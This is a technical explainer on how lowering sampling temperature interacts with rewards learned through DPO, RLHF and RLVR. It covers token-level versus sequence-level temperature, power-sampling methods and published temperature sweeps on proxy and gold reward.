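In the same example, the split between reward and likelihood depends on the reference model. The final model's preference for y consists of 3 units of reward against 1 of likelihood when measured from the DPO model, and 10 against 8 when measured from the pretrained model. Measuring from the pretrained model counts supervised fine-tuning as reward, although it only taught the model to imitate examples, including when to stop and how to lay out an answer. The choice of reference doesn't change the samples at a given temperature, but it must be specified before we can say how much of the sharpening is due to reward. For the effect of one stage, the natural choice is the model from which that stage began.

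The reference also affects the size of the implicit reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues report that it can make implicit rewards decline during DPO training, because the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, the average log-ratio of those responses will tend to fall as the tuned model moves away from the reference, so a negative log-ratio is not a sign of a bad response.

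### Reinforcement learning without a fixed penalty

RLVR often has no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* dropped it and described this as common practice, whereas its predecessor in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) had used a coefficient of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists removing the penalty as one technique in a widely used recipe. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps a penalty that ties the model to its frozen starting point. These examples don't show how common the penalty is, but they suggest reading a model's technical report before assuming it was trained with one.

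Without a penalty (β = 0), training has no tilted policy as its target, so the log-ratios depend on when training stopped and the path the optimizer took. Even so, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* cites earlier findings that RLVR changes few token distributions, mostly those where the model was uncertain. At the other tokens, a low temperature mainly sharpens the distribution the model had before RLVR.

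Some recipes penalize departure from a recent snapshot of the model instead of a fixed reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used such a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, for its baseline in experiments that trained models from scratch. Removing it made the baseline collapse when rewards were sparse. A penalty of this kind limits each step but not the total distance. If every step reached its own optimum, k steps would give

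π_ref(y) × exp(k r(y)/β), rescaled,

so the effective KL coefficient is β/k and keeps falling for as long as training continues.

Even a penalty to a fixed reference may not lead to the tilted policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It measures each one's advantage, A, as the distance of its reward from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the standard GRPO penalty behaves near its solution like KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models in the opposite order from RLHF. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives

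π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

with A(y) now the expected advantage of y. The factor rises with reward but isn't exponential in it. Vojnovic and Yun find that using the ordinary KL divergence and dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the RLHF form.

The difference is smaller than it looks when rewards are 0 or 1, because all correct responses to a prompt get one factor and all incorrect ones get another. The result is still a tilted policy, but its effective β varies by prompt. With large groups and a coefficient of 0.04, the formula requires the model to be right at least 99.8 percent of the time on any question its reference can answer at all. A model that still solves a problem only half the time after such training has stopped far short of that point. GRPO also learns nothing directly from a prompt when every response in the group gets the same score, even if all are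 wrong.

### Correlating the log-ratio with the score

You can check the fit directly if you have the tuned model, its reference model and the scorer used in training. The first step is to sample about a hundred responses to one prompt from the tuned model at T = 1. For each response, you then sum log π − log π_ref over all tokens, including the end-of-response token, and plot the sum against the score. If the model is the tilted policy, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. If the line has a different slope, the reciprocal of that slope is the effective β. You can estimate an effective β the same way for a model trained without a penalty. It's best to repeat this for many prompts without pooling the points, because each prompt adds its own unknown constant to the sum.

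With ρ now measured on these samples, the correlation enters the condition for expected reward directly:

dE[r]/d(1/T) = ρ × sd(r) × sd(log-ratio) + Cov(r, log π_ref).

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10 and the covariance is −3. If ρ = 0.8, the rate is +5 and a slightly lower temperature raises the expected score. If ρ = 0.2, the rate is −1 and the expected score falls. When the correlation is weak, lowering the temperature can still have a large effect on the model, but it mostly amplifies something other than this score, such as favoured wordings, errors from unlabelled responses or the preferences of another tuning stage.

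The correlation can also be weak even when the model fits the formula. A heavily tuned model may produce only responses with nearly equal scores, which leaves little variation in score for the log-ratio to correlate with. Adding samples from the reference model widens the range and gives a better test of the fit, though the formula for the rate needs samples from the tuned model alone. For a DPO model, an outside reward model may have learned from different raters than the model did. A strong correlation can mislead if both the log-ratio and the score grow with length, so it's worth repeating the comparison among responses of similar length. A strong correlation also doesn't show that the score reflects what people wanted.

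People sometimes assume the correlation instead of measuring it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), for instance, uses the summed log-ratio as a stand-in for a reward model's score. Ranking accuracy on stored preference pairs, the more common test, is a poor guide to how a model's own samples behave. For DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between that accuracy and how often the model's responses won comparisons.

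The check is practical mainly for open models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that Olmo-3-7B-Think has public checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, so anyone can compute separate log-ratios for DPO and RLVR, and for changes within each stage. Users of a hosted model normally can't access its reference model, and some commercial models also ignore or reject a temperature setting.

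## Temperature per token and temperature over whole responses

The formulas so far assume a sequence-level temperature, which rescales the distribution over whole responses once, whereas ordinary decoding rescales the distribution over next tokens at every step. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two procedures generally sample from different distributions, and note that people often assume otherwise.

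### One rescaling or many

The proof compares the weight that each procedure gives to a candidate for the next token. The token's ordinary probability is a sum over every way the response could continue from it. Token-level temperature raises this sum to the power 1/T, while sequence-level temperature raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T before summing. Compared with token-level temperature, sequence-level temperature therefore favors tokens with one very likely continuation over tokens whose probability is spread across many less likely continuations.

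Suppose a response starts with *a* (probability 0.4) or *b* (probability 0.6). *a* has one possible continuation and *b* has three equally likely ones, so each complete response that starts with *b* has probability 0.2. At T = 0.5, token-level sampling squares 0.4 and 0.6 to get 0.16 and 0.36, so the probability of starting with *a* is 0.16/0.52, or 31 percent. Sequence-level sampling squares the probabilities of the four complete responses, which gives 0.16 for the one that starts with *a* and 0.04 for each of the others. The probability of starting with *a* is then 0.16/0.28, or 57 percent.

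| Temperature | Starts with a, token-level | Starts with a, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| Limit at 0 | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding starts with *b* and produces a response with probability 0.2, although the most probable response has probability 0.4. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) state in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even when responses are only two tokens long. If *b* had 1,000 equally likely continuations instead of three, then at T = 0.1 token-level sampling would start with *a* about 2 percent of the time, while sequence-level sampling would practically always start with *a*.

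In general, a response of n tokens has the following probability under token-level temperature:

π(y)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

Here Z_t is the sum of all next-token probabilities at step t, each raised to the power 1/T. Sequence-level temperature divides by a single constant instead. For T below 1, Z_t is close to 1 when the model is nearly sure of the next token, and smaller when it is unsure. Dividing by a smaller Z_t gives a response more weight, so token-level temperature favours responses that pass through uncertain steps more than sequence-level temperature does. In the example at T = 0.5, the second step has a Z of 1 after a and 1/3 after b, so dividing by Z triples the weight of every response that starts with b.

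*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) expresses the difference between the two kinds of temperature using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Per-token temperature adds an extra term to a response's log-probability, which is (1/T − 1) times the sum of the Rényi entropies at each token. The two kinds of temperature are equivalent if this sum is the same for all responses, and also for single-token answers.

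### What a tuned model's token probabilities measure

Token-level temperature can lower the expected reward of a perfectly tuned model. Suppose the reference model gives each of the four responses in the example a probability of 0.25, the response starting with a scores 1, the others score 0, and β = 1.44. Tuning then doubles the odds of the response starting with a, since e^(1/1.44) is about 2, and produces the model in the example. Expected reward equals the probability of starting with a, which the table shows rising from 0.4 to 1 under sequence-level temperature and falling from 0.4 to 0 under token-level temperature.

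The reason lies in what the token probabilities of a tuned model encode. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that for an ideal tuned model

log π(token) = (Q − V)/β

where Q is the "soft" value of choosing that token and V is the soft value of the position before the choice. Q counts the reward still to come, plus β times the reference model's log-likelihood, plus β times the entropy of the choices that remain. It assumes that the model will make those later choices at T = 1.

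All four responses are equally likely under the reference model, so its likelihoods can be left out. Starting with a is then worth 1, its reward. Starting with b earns no reward but leaves three equally likely continuations, whose entropy is worth β × log 3, or 1.58, so the tuned model prefers b at T = 1.

Halving the temperature halves the weight on entropy, so the value of b should fall from 1.58 to 0.79, below that of a. Sequence-level temperature accounts for this change, but token-level temperature still uses the old value of 1.58 and favors b more strongly. In the limit, greedy decoding always picks b, whose higher value came from having three possible continuations, and then produces only one of them.

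Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the correct next-token probability under sequence-level temperature is the token-level one times a factor ζ, rescaled. For each candidate token, ζ is the sum over all completions of their conditional probability raised to the power 1/T. Substituting the soft values gives, for an ideal tuned model,

ζ = exp((V_new − V_old)/(βT))

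where V_old is the soft value of the position after the token, calculated for T = 1, and V_new is its value at the new temperature. Leaving out ζ is therefore the same as not updating the values.

The claim that a lower temperature amplifies the reward needs a correction for ordinary token-by-token decoding. The reward and the reference log-likelihood are still both multiplied by 1/T, but the log odds between two responses also include a third term, the difference in their accumulated Rényi entropy times (1/T − 1). This term depends on how spread out the tuned model's next-token distributions were over each response, and it can outweigh the other two, as it does in the example.

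The rule for expected reward gains a term as well. At T = 1,

dE[r]/d(1/T) = Var(r)/β + Cov(r, log π_ref) + Cov(r, h)

where h is the sum of the ordinary (Shannon) entropies of the next-token distributions along the response. In the example, the three terms are 0.17, 0 and −0.26, so expected reward starts to fall at a rate of 0.10. Below T = 1 the rule keeps its form, but h becomes the average surprise (the negative log-probability under the unsharpened model) of the sharpened next-token draws, summed over steps. Anyone who can see the model's full next-token distributions can compute h while sampling. The guarantee that E[r] + β E[log π_ref] never decreases is also lost, since in the example the second part stays constant while the first falls.

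The extra term isn't always harmful. Each additional token lowers a response's log-likelihood, so sequence-level temperature tends to favour short responses. It also penalizes an answer that can be worded in many ways, because the answer's probability is divided among the wordings. Adding h compares each token's log-probability with the average for that step, so an extra token isn't penalized just for adding length. If the best responses are long or can be worded in many ways, token-level temperature may raise the reward more than sequence-level temperature does. The difference may also be small in practice, since Tan and colleagues found that token-level samplers came close to sequence-level ones in experiments covered in the next section.

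### Searching for the most probable response

The most probable response of an ideal tuned model maximizes r + β log π_ref, so searching for likely text under such a model is already a search for reward, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. Beam search is a simple version that extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable extensions. This brings it closer than greedy decoding to the zero-temperature limit over whole responses.

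Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, which they tuned with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, using three values of β. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries that people had preferred. Adding beams makes the search for summaries with high probability under the tuned model more thorough. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over a single beam. With still more beams, the win rate declined and the summaries became much longer, which they interpret as over-optimization of the learned reward.

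### Approximating a sequence-level temperature

Sampling at a sequence-level temperature between 0 and 1 is harder than searching, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every possible response. Methods that approximate this sampling are called power sampling, after the power distribution they target.

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose rescaling constant is unknown. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a token-level temperature of 0.25, then makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. Each attempt picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how probable the two versions are under the target and how readily the proposal method would produce each one. The target probabilities enter only as a ratio, so the unknown constant cancels. With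 unlimited attempts, the samples would follow the power distribution exactly. Even ten attempts per block require generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Power-SMC, a method by Azizi and colleagues, uses sequential Monte Carlo. It generates 64 candidate responses in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between the distribution it draws tokens from and the power distribution. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies candidates with large weights and drops those with small ones. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among all ways of drawing the next token without looking ahead, ordinary token-level temperature T keeps the weights most stable. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 28 times as long.

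Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. Their program generates eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates for the next piece of text, and favours candidates whose continuations have high probability under the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per prompt, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

They illustrate the benefit with an invented model that answers 2 + 2. It guesses with probability 0.6, and 55 percent of its guesses are right. Otherwise it plans first and is right 95 percent of the time. At T = 0.25, it plans about 16 percent of the time with token-level sampling and about 55 percent with sequence-level sampling. Calculated from these probabilities, its accuracy is 71 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.25, it is 74 percent with token-level sampling and 86 percent with sequence-level sampling.

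### Results on base models and tuned models

Most of the evidence on power sampling concerns base models, although the papers often call their starting model "base" even when it had already been instruction-tuned. The table below separates the two kinds and gives the percentage of MATH500 problems answered correctly, with both lower temperatures at 0.25. MH stands for Metropolis–Hastings and SMC for sequential Monte Carlo.

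| Model | Kind | T = 1 | Token-level | Sequence-level, approximate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 (MH) | Karan and Du |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 (MH) | Karan and Du |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Instruction-tuned | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 (MH) | Karan and Du |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | Instruction-tuned | 55.5 | 66.4 | 68.8 (modified MH) | Zhou and colleagues |
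| Qwen3-4B | Tuned for reasoning | 73.6 | 74.0 | 77.8 (SMC) | Azizi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Tuned with GRPO | 49.2 | 41.2 | 50.2 (lookahead) | Ji and colleagues |

Figures are comparable only within a row. For example, for Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1, Karan and Du report 49.8 percent and Zhou et al. report 35.9 percent. Ji et al. and Azizi et al. give baseline figures identical to Karan and Du's for both Qwen2.5 models, so these probably aren't separate measurements.

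On Karan and Du's three models, token-level temperature produces between three fifths and four fifths of the total gain. Their power sampler brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to the 78.5 percent it reached after reinforcement learning with GRPO. These gains on base models come from favouring likely text, without a learned reward.

The last row is the most relevant to reward amplification because DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL was trained to get mathematics problems right, so accuracy is close to the reward it was trained on. Lowering its token-level temperature reduced its accuracy by 8 percentage points, or 40 problems out of 500. The lookahead sampler raised accuracy by 1 point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. Ji and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had already sharpened the model. That would explain why a lower temperature helps little, but not why it clearly reduces accuracy.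 Outdated values, as in the example with a and b, are one possible cause of the drop, though the paper doesn't test for this.

Qwen3-4B shows a similar pattern on other tasks. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it scored 46.8 percent with ordinary sampling, 40.8 with token-level temperature, and 50.6 with Power-SMC. Azizi and colleagues think that strong sharpening from the first token cuts the model's reasoning short. Power-SMC avoids this by lowering the temperature gradually over the first 100 tokens, and that schedule may account for part of its advantage. Metropolis–Hastings, which has no such schedule, scored 45.7, slightly below ordinary sampling.

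Evidence on human-style preferences is more limited and mixed. Karan and Du used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to everyday requests with its own. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the one tuned model, low token-level temperature did at least as well as power sampling, the sequence-level approximation, with win rates of 18.2 and 17.7 percent respectively, compared with 14.8 percent at T = 1. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate was 7.1 percent at T = 1, 5.3 percent with low token-level temperature and 8.6 percent with power sampling.

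### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that all three methods fail to sample from the power distribution at realistic computing budgets. In their 400-step runs of Metropolis–Hastings, as the target temperature fell, the sampler accepted almost only revisions that raised the likelihood, and then got stuck. In their test of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, the effective number of candidates fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. They also argued that the single most likely trial continuation dominates the lookahead method's estimate of ζ.

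They propose that the samplers work by selecting likely text, without matching the target. To test this, they generated 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. On MATH500, this method scored 70.0 percent with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC. With the instruction-tuned version, both methods scored 76.9 percent. The method did worse than Power-SMC on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But choosing the complete response with the highest average log-likelihood per token matched or slightly beat Power-SMC there on all three models they tested.

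Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that better sampling still matters. Karan and Du's program chooses where to revise uniformly at random, so in a long answer it rarely reconsiders an early choice such as the method of proof. Zhou and colleagues instead favour positions where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises. This raised the MATH500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4 to 71.9 percent. With two other base models and three benchmarks, it also beat choosing the most likely of several ordinary samples in all six comparisons, using roughly as many tokens. But the new method also found more probable responses than the old one, so its success fits either explanation.

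If Talwar and colleagues are right, the exponent in a power sampler doesn't reliably set the temperature. In their plot for one MATH500 question, Power-SMC's samples had nearly the same likelihoods at target temperatures of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.25. Researchers who vary the exponent may therefore learn little about how reward would respond to a true sequence-level temperature.

This also affects attempts to find the best exponent. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the best exponent varied by question. Using T = 0.5 for every question scored an average of 13 percentage points lower than using the best of five settings for each, and T = 0.25 scored 17 points lower. Part of that gap must be luck, because the best setting for each question was picked from five noisy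 scores. Their theory applies to exact sequence-level sampling and is the covariance rule with correctness as the reward.

Talwar and colleagues tried to get closer to the power distribution itself by training models to imitate it at T = 0.25, using the original model's log-likelihood as part of the reward. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA, compared with 75.4 and 35.1 for token-level temperature. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained 2 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The training loss measures the distance to the target only up to an unknown constant, so the loss alone doesn't show how close the models came.

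The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, as expected with a target that penalizes every token. Talwar and colleagues believe the instruction-tuned models avoided this because they had learned appropriate answer lengths during tuning.

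## Measuring reward at different temperatures

The formulas give the conditions under which a lower temperature raises expected reward, but finding out whether a particular model meets them requires measurement. The direct method is a temperature sweep, in which researchers sample the tuned model at several temperatures and score the outputs. Results from published sweeps differ even in the direction of the effect, partly because researchers measured different things.

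### How to run a sweep

Researchers can draw many responses to each prompt in a fixed set at every temperature. For each response, they record the proxy reward, the gold reward, the number of tokens, and the log-likelihood under the reference model, summed over all tokens. They should always calculate that log-likelihood at T = 1, whatever temperature produced the response, because otherwise figures from different temperatures aren't comparable.

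Rewards are comparable only within a prompt, because preference data leave an unknown constant for each one. The change in reward between two temperatures avoids this problem:

Δ(T) = average over prompts of [r̄_T(x) − r̄_1(x)]

Here r̄_T(x) is the average reward of the responses to prompt x at temperature T. The unknown constant appears in both terms and cancels. The differences for individual prompts are also worth keeping, because large changes in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

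The number of samples needed depends on whether you want the overall trend or the effect on each prompt. If rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, two responses per prompt leave an error of about 0.7 in each prompt's average, but only about 0.02 in the overall average across 1,000 prompts. Two responses are therefore enough to measure the trend, but not to show which prompts gain or lose reward. With 32 responses, the error for a single prompt falls to about 0.18. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) used 32 responses per prompt in accuracy sweeps on nine models, with the same prompts at every temperature. At temperature zero, one response per prompt is enough.

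Other decoding settings can distort the result. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. If the program applies the temperature before nucleus sampling, a lower temperature also shrinks the set of permitted tokens. It's simplest to turn both methods off. A limit on response length can also distort the result, so the experimenter should record which responses reached it.

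The reference model needs the same sweep. If its reward rises just as much when the temperature drops, the tuned model's gain may come mostly from avoiding unlikely text rather than from the learned reward.

Many studies report a win rate against a fixed opponent instead of an average reward, and a change in temperature can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose greedy decoding always scores 1, while sampling at T = 1 scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half. Against an opponent that always scores 0.5, greedy decoding wins every comparison and sampling wins half, but sampling has the higher average reward (1.5 versus 1).

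### Sweeps that favour low temperatures

The clearest evidence for a low temperature comes from people comparing outputs of the same model. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used PPO to tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries at T = 1 to its greedy ones only 17 percent of the time. GPT-4 picked the T = 1 summaries 13 percent of the time when asked only for the better summary, and 12 percent when the prompt also mentioned concision.

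The researchers also compared summaries sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1 with human-written ones. The PPO model did best at T = 0, where it won 57 percent of the time, and at high temperatures it could do as badly as untuned GPT-J. The DPO model won about 61 percent at T = 0, and its win rate varied much less with temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, lowering the temperature from 0.25 to 0 raised the DPO model's win rate from 31 to 36 percent and the PPO model's from 23 to 26 percent.

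These gains don't show that the low temperature amplified a learned reward. In the same human study, a model with only supervised fine-tuning, sampled at T = 0.25, won 43 percent of its comparisons with the greedy PPO model, compared with 17 percent for the PPO model sampled at T = 1. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding unlikely text, which also helps a model with no preference tuning.

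Two other papers report similar results. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. The win rate peaked at about 20.5 percent under greedy decoding and declined at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a model trained on a reward recovered from example answers had a slightly lower win rate at T = 1 than at lower temperatures.

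*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict the PPO result. On the same Reddit task, DPO did better as the temperature fell but PPO did worse, which the paper attributes to PPO having been trained at T = 1. However, these results are win rates between training methods, so PPO may have improved, but by less than the other methods. *GOPO* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares two training methods with each other at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which doesn't show whether either improves as the temperature changes.

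### A peak at 0.7, and a rise with temperature

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that models from several training methods had the highest gold reward at a temperature of 0.7, and considerably lower reward at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The RSO method was a partial exception, as its reward changed little between 1.0 and 0.7. The researchers tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, on requests for help, using a KL coefficient of 0.1. They measured gold reward with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B.

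UltraRM-13B also labelled the training pairs, so the gold reward is close to the reward that training was meant to raise. A drop in gold reward at low temperatures therefore means that sharpening lowered the intended reward. The earlier formulas allow the gold reward to peak at a nonzero temperature, both for a single prompt and for an average over many.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that responses sampled at higher temperatures had higher average reward and lower average log-likelihood under the reference model. They used a reference model, a reward model and a model tuned with RLHF on that reward, all based on Llama 2 7B. They drew two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of truncation method and temperature, with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5.

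| Source | Tuned model | Measure | Temperatures | Highest scores at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B, PPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| *Multi-Preference Optimization* | Mistral 7B | Win rate, corrected for length | 0 and above | 0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Open-LLaMA 3B | Gold reward | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Proxy reward used in training | 0.5 to 1.5 | High temperatures |

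The results disagree even over the same range of temperatures. As temperature rises from 0.5 to 1, the PPO model's win rate falls, Xiong's gold reward peaks, and Tan's proxy reward rises.

Tan and colleagues' main statistic is a correlation of −0.93 between average reward and average log-likelihood. To calculate it, they resampled the 2,000 responses from each combination into 2,000 collections of 200,000 draws. Each collection reuses each response about a hundred times, so the averages from the same combination are nearly identical, with a spread about ten times smaller than the real sampling error. The 50,000 collections therefore amount to about 25 independent points. A strong correlation also doesn't show that the effect was large, because very small differences in reward would produce one if they closely tracked log-likelihood.

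Tan and colleagues found the opposite relationship for individual responses, with a rank correlation of +0.38 between reward and log-likelihood. They describe the reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups differs from the trend between them.

### Testing the typicality explanation

Tan and colleagues attribute their result to a theorem about typical samples. It starts from the formula for an ideal tuned model, log π = log π_ref + r/β minus a constant. Over many responses sampled at T = 1, the average of log π approaches minus the model's entropy, which is fixed. The average log-likelihood under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β must therefore also approach a fixed number. They argue that if one large collection of responses has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average log-likelihood under the reference model.

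The theorem is correct but doesn't imply a trade-off between collections. As a collection grows, its average reward and average log-likelihood each converge, as does their sum, so all large collections from one model have nearly the same values of both. Small differences remain, but for independent draws, the linear correlation between the two averages equals the correlation between reward and log-likelihood in a single draw. If individual responses with higher reward tend to be more likely, collections with higher average reward will also tend to have higher average log-likelihood.

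Tan and colleagues did find a correlation of −0.92 in a simulation with 1,000 artificial strings. But they built the simulation's collections of strings to cover ten bands of average log-likelihood, and calculated the correlation only from those whose total was close to the fixed number. This selection produces the trade-off by itself, because when two quantities add up to roughly the same total, one must fall as the other rises.

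Temperature also changes the total. The theorem applies to samples at T = 1. Under sequence-level sampling, the average of log π rises as the temperature falls, so reward and log-likelihood can both rise. In the earlier three-response example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raises expected reward but lowers expected log-likelihood from −1.70 to −1.88. Once the temperature is below 0.18, lowering it further reduces expected reward and raises expected log-likelihood. Only the second pattern matches Tan and colleagues' results.

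An appendix to their paper argues that changing the sampling method for a tuned model is equivalent to changing only its reference model. The derivation assumes that the sampling method removes some tokens and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This is true of top-k and nucleus sampling, but temperature changes the relative probabilities and therefore the reward factor. Even for truncation, one reported result conflicts with their account. They write that nucleus sampling gave lower reward with a threshold of 0.95 than with 0.90, and describe this as expected. But the 0.95 threshold keeps more of the unlikely tokens, so by their account it should have given higher reward.

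A repeat of the experiment on a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B model, using its implicit reward, gave a correlation of −0.97. The implicit reward subtracts the reference log-likelihood, so the two move in opposite directions whenever a change of temperature alters log π_ref more than it alters log π in the same direction. This second result is therefore weaker support than its size suggests.

### Likelihood, length and pooling

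None of these papers tests why reward rose with temperature in one sweep and fell in others. The explanations below are inferences from the formulas and from how the researchers collected their data.

The Llama 2 model may fail the condition for a lower temperature to raise reward. Its better responses would then be so unlikely under the reference model, compared with its worse ones, that lowering the temperature would make them even less likely. The correlation of +0.38 between reward and likelihood doesn't rule this out, because it pools responses to 1,000 different prompts and the condition applies to each prompt separately.

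Pooling responses across prompts can reverse the relationship between reward and likelihood, as the table below shows. For each prompt, the response with the higher reward is less likely, but the correlation over all four responses is strongly positive.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 1 | 5 | −20 |
| Simple question | 2 | 6 | −30 |
| Difficult question | 3 | 1 | −100 |
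| Difficult question | 4 | 2 | −110 |

Pooling could explain the positive correlation between individual responses, but not why average reward rose with temperature, because every temperature used the same prompts.

Tan and colleagues' data could show whether reward and log-likelihood are negatively related within prompts. The researchers drew two responses to each prompt under every combination of settings. For each pair, one could multiply the difference in reward by the difference in log-likelihood. Half the average of these products estimates the covariance within prompts.

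Response length is another possible explanation. Longer responses nearly always have a lower total log-likelihood, and reward models often prefer them, so any setting that lengthens responses can lower likelihood and raise reward together. Xiong and colleagues suspected that length accounted for part of the improvement from their training method, since the average response length grew from 161 to 263 over three rounds of training. In a larger experiment, correcting for length reduced their model's win rate from 30.5 to 24.2 percent. They reported average lengths for each training method but not for each temperature, so it's unclear whether length contributed to the peak at 0.7.

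A lower temperature can make responses longer or shorter. Suppose a model has the same probability of stopping after every sentence. The expected number of sentences is then 1 divided by that probability.

| Probability of stopping at T = 1 | Sentences at T = 0.5 | Sentences at T = 1 | Sentences at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Lowering the temperature lengthens responses from a model that is more likely to continue than to stop, and shortens responses from a model that is more likely to stop. If a reward model simply gave longer responses higher scores, lowering the temperature would raise the first model's reward and reduce the second's. Temperature sweeps on the two models could then support opposite conclusions even if the responses answered the prompts equally well. Comparing reward among responses of similar length would help separate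 the effect of length from that of answer quality.

The difference between token-level and sequence-level temperature probably doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' result. They used a Metropolis–Hastings procedure to correct their token-level samples to match sampling over whole responses. It accepted more than 95 percent of the samples, so the correction changed little, and the results were similar without it.

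The sweeps may also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different measures. Tan and colleagues scored responses with the reward model they had used to tune their model, whereas the other researchers used people, GPT-4 or a separate reward model. A high temperature could raise a model's score from the reward model it was tuned with while making its answers worse by an independent standard.

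### When proxy and gold reward move apart

Measuring both kinds of reward in the same sweep would show whether a low temperature amplifies errors in the proxy. There are four possible patterns as the temperature falls:

| Proxy reward | Gold reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Sharpening favours responses that are better by both measures |
| Rises | Falls | Sharpening favours responses that the proxy overrates |
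| Falls | Rises | Sharpening favours ordinary responses over unusual ones that the proxy overrates |
| Falls | Falls | Sharpening favours likely text, or training errors, at the expense of quality |

Harmful reward amplification produces the second pattern. The fourth is also harmful, but the learned reward doesn't cause it. Proxy and gold rewards usually have different scales, so their curves should be in comparable units, such as standard deviations within a prompt at T = 1. The gold reward must also be independent of training. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, an error in UltraRM-13B would affect both the training labels and the gold reward, so their sweep couldn't reveal it.

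The method comes from research on training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted proxy and gold reward against a model's distance from its starting point and found the pattern described earlier, in which only the gold reward eventually falls. Xiong and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that a proxy becomes less reliable as a model moves further from its starting distribution. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO at several sampling temperatures, saw a slight decline in performance late in training, and asked whether it was reward overoptimization.

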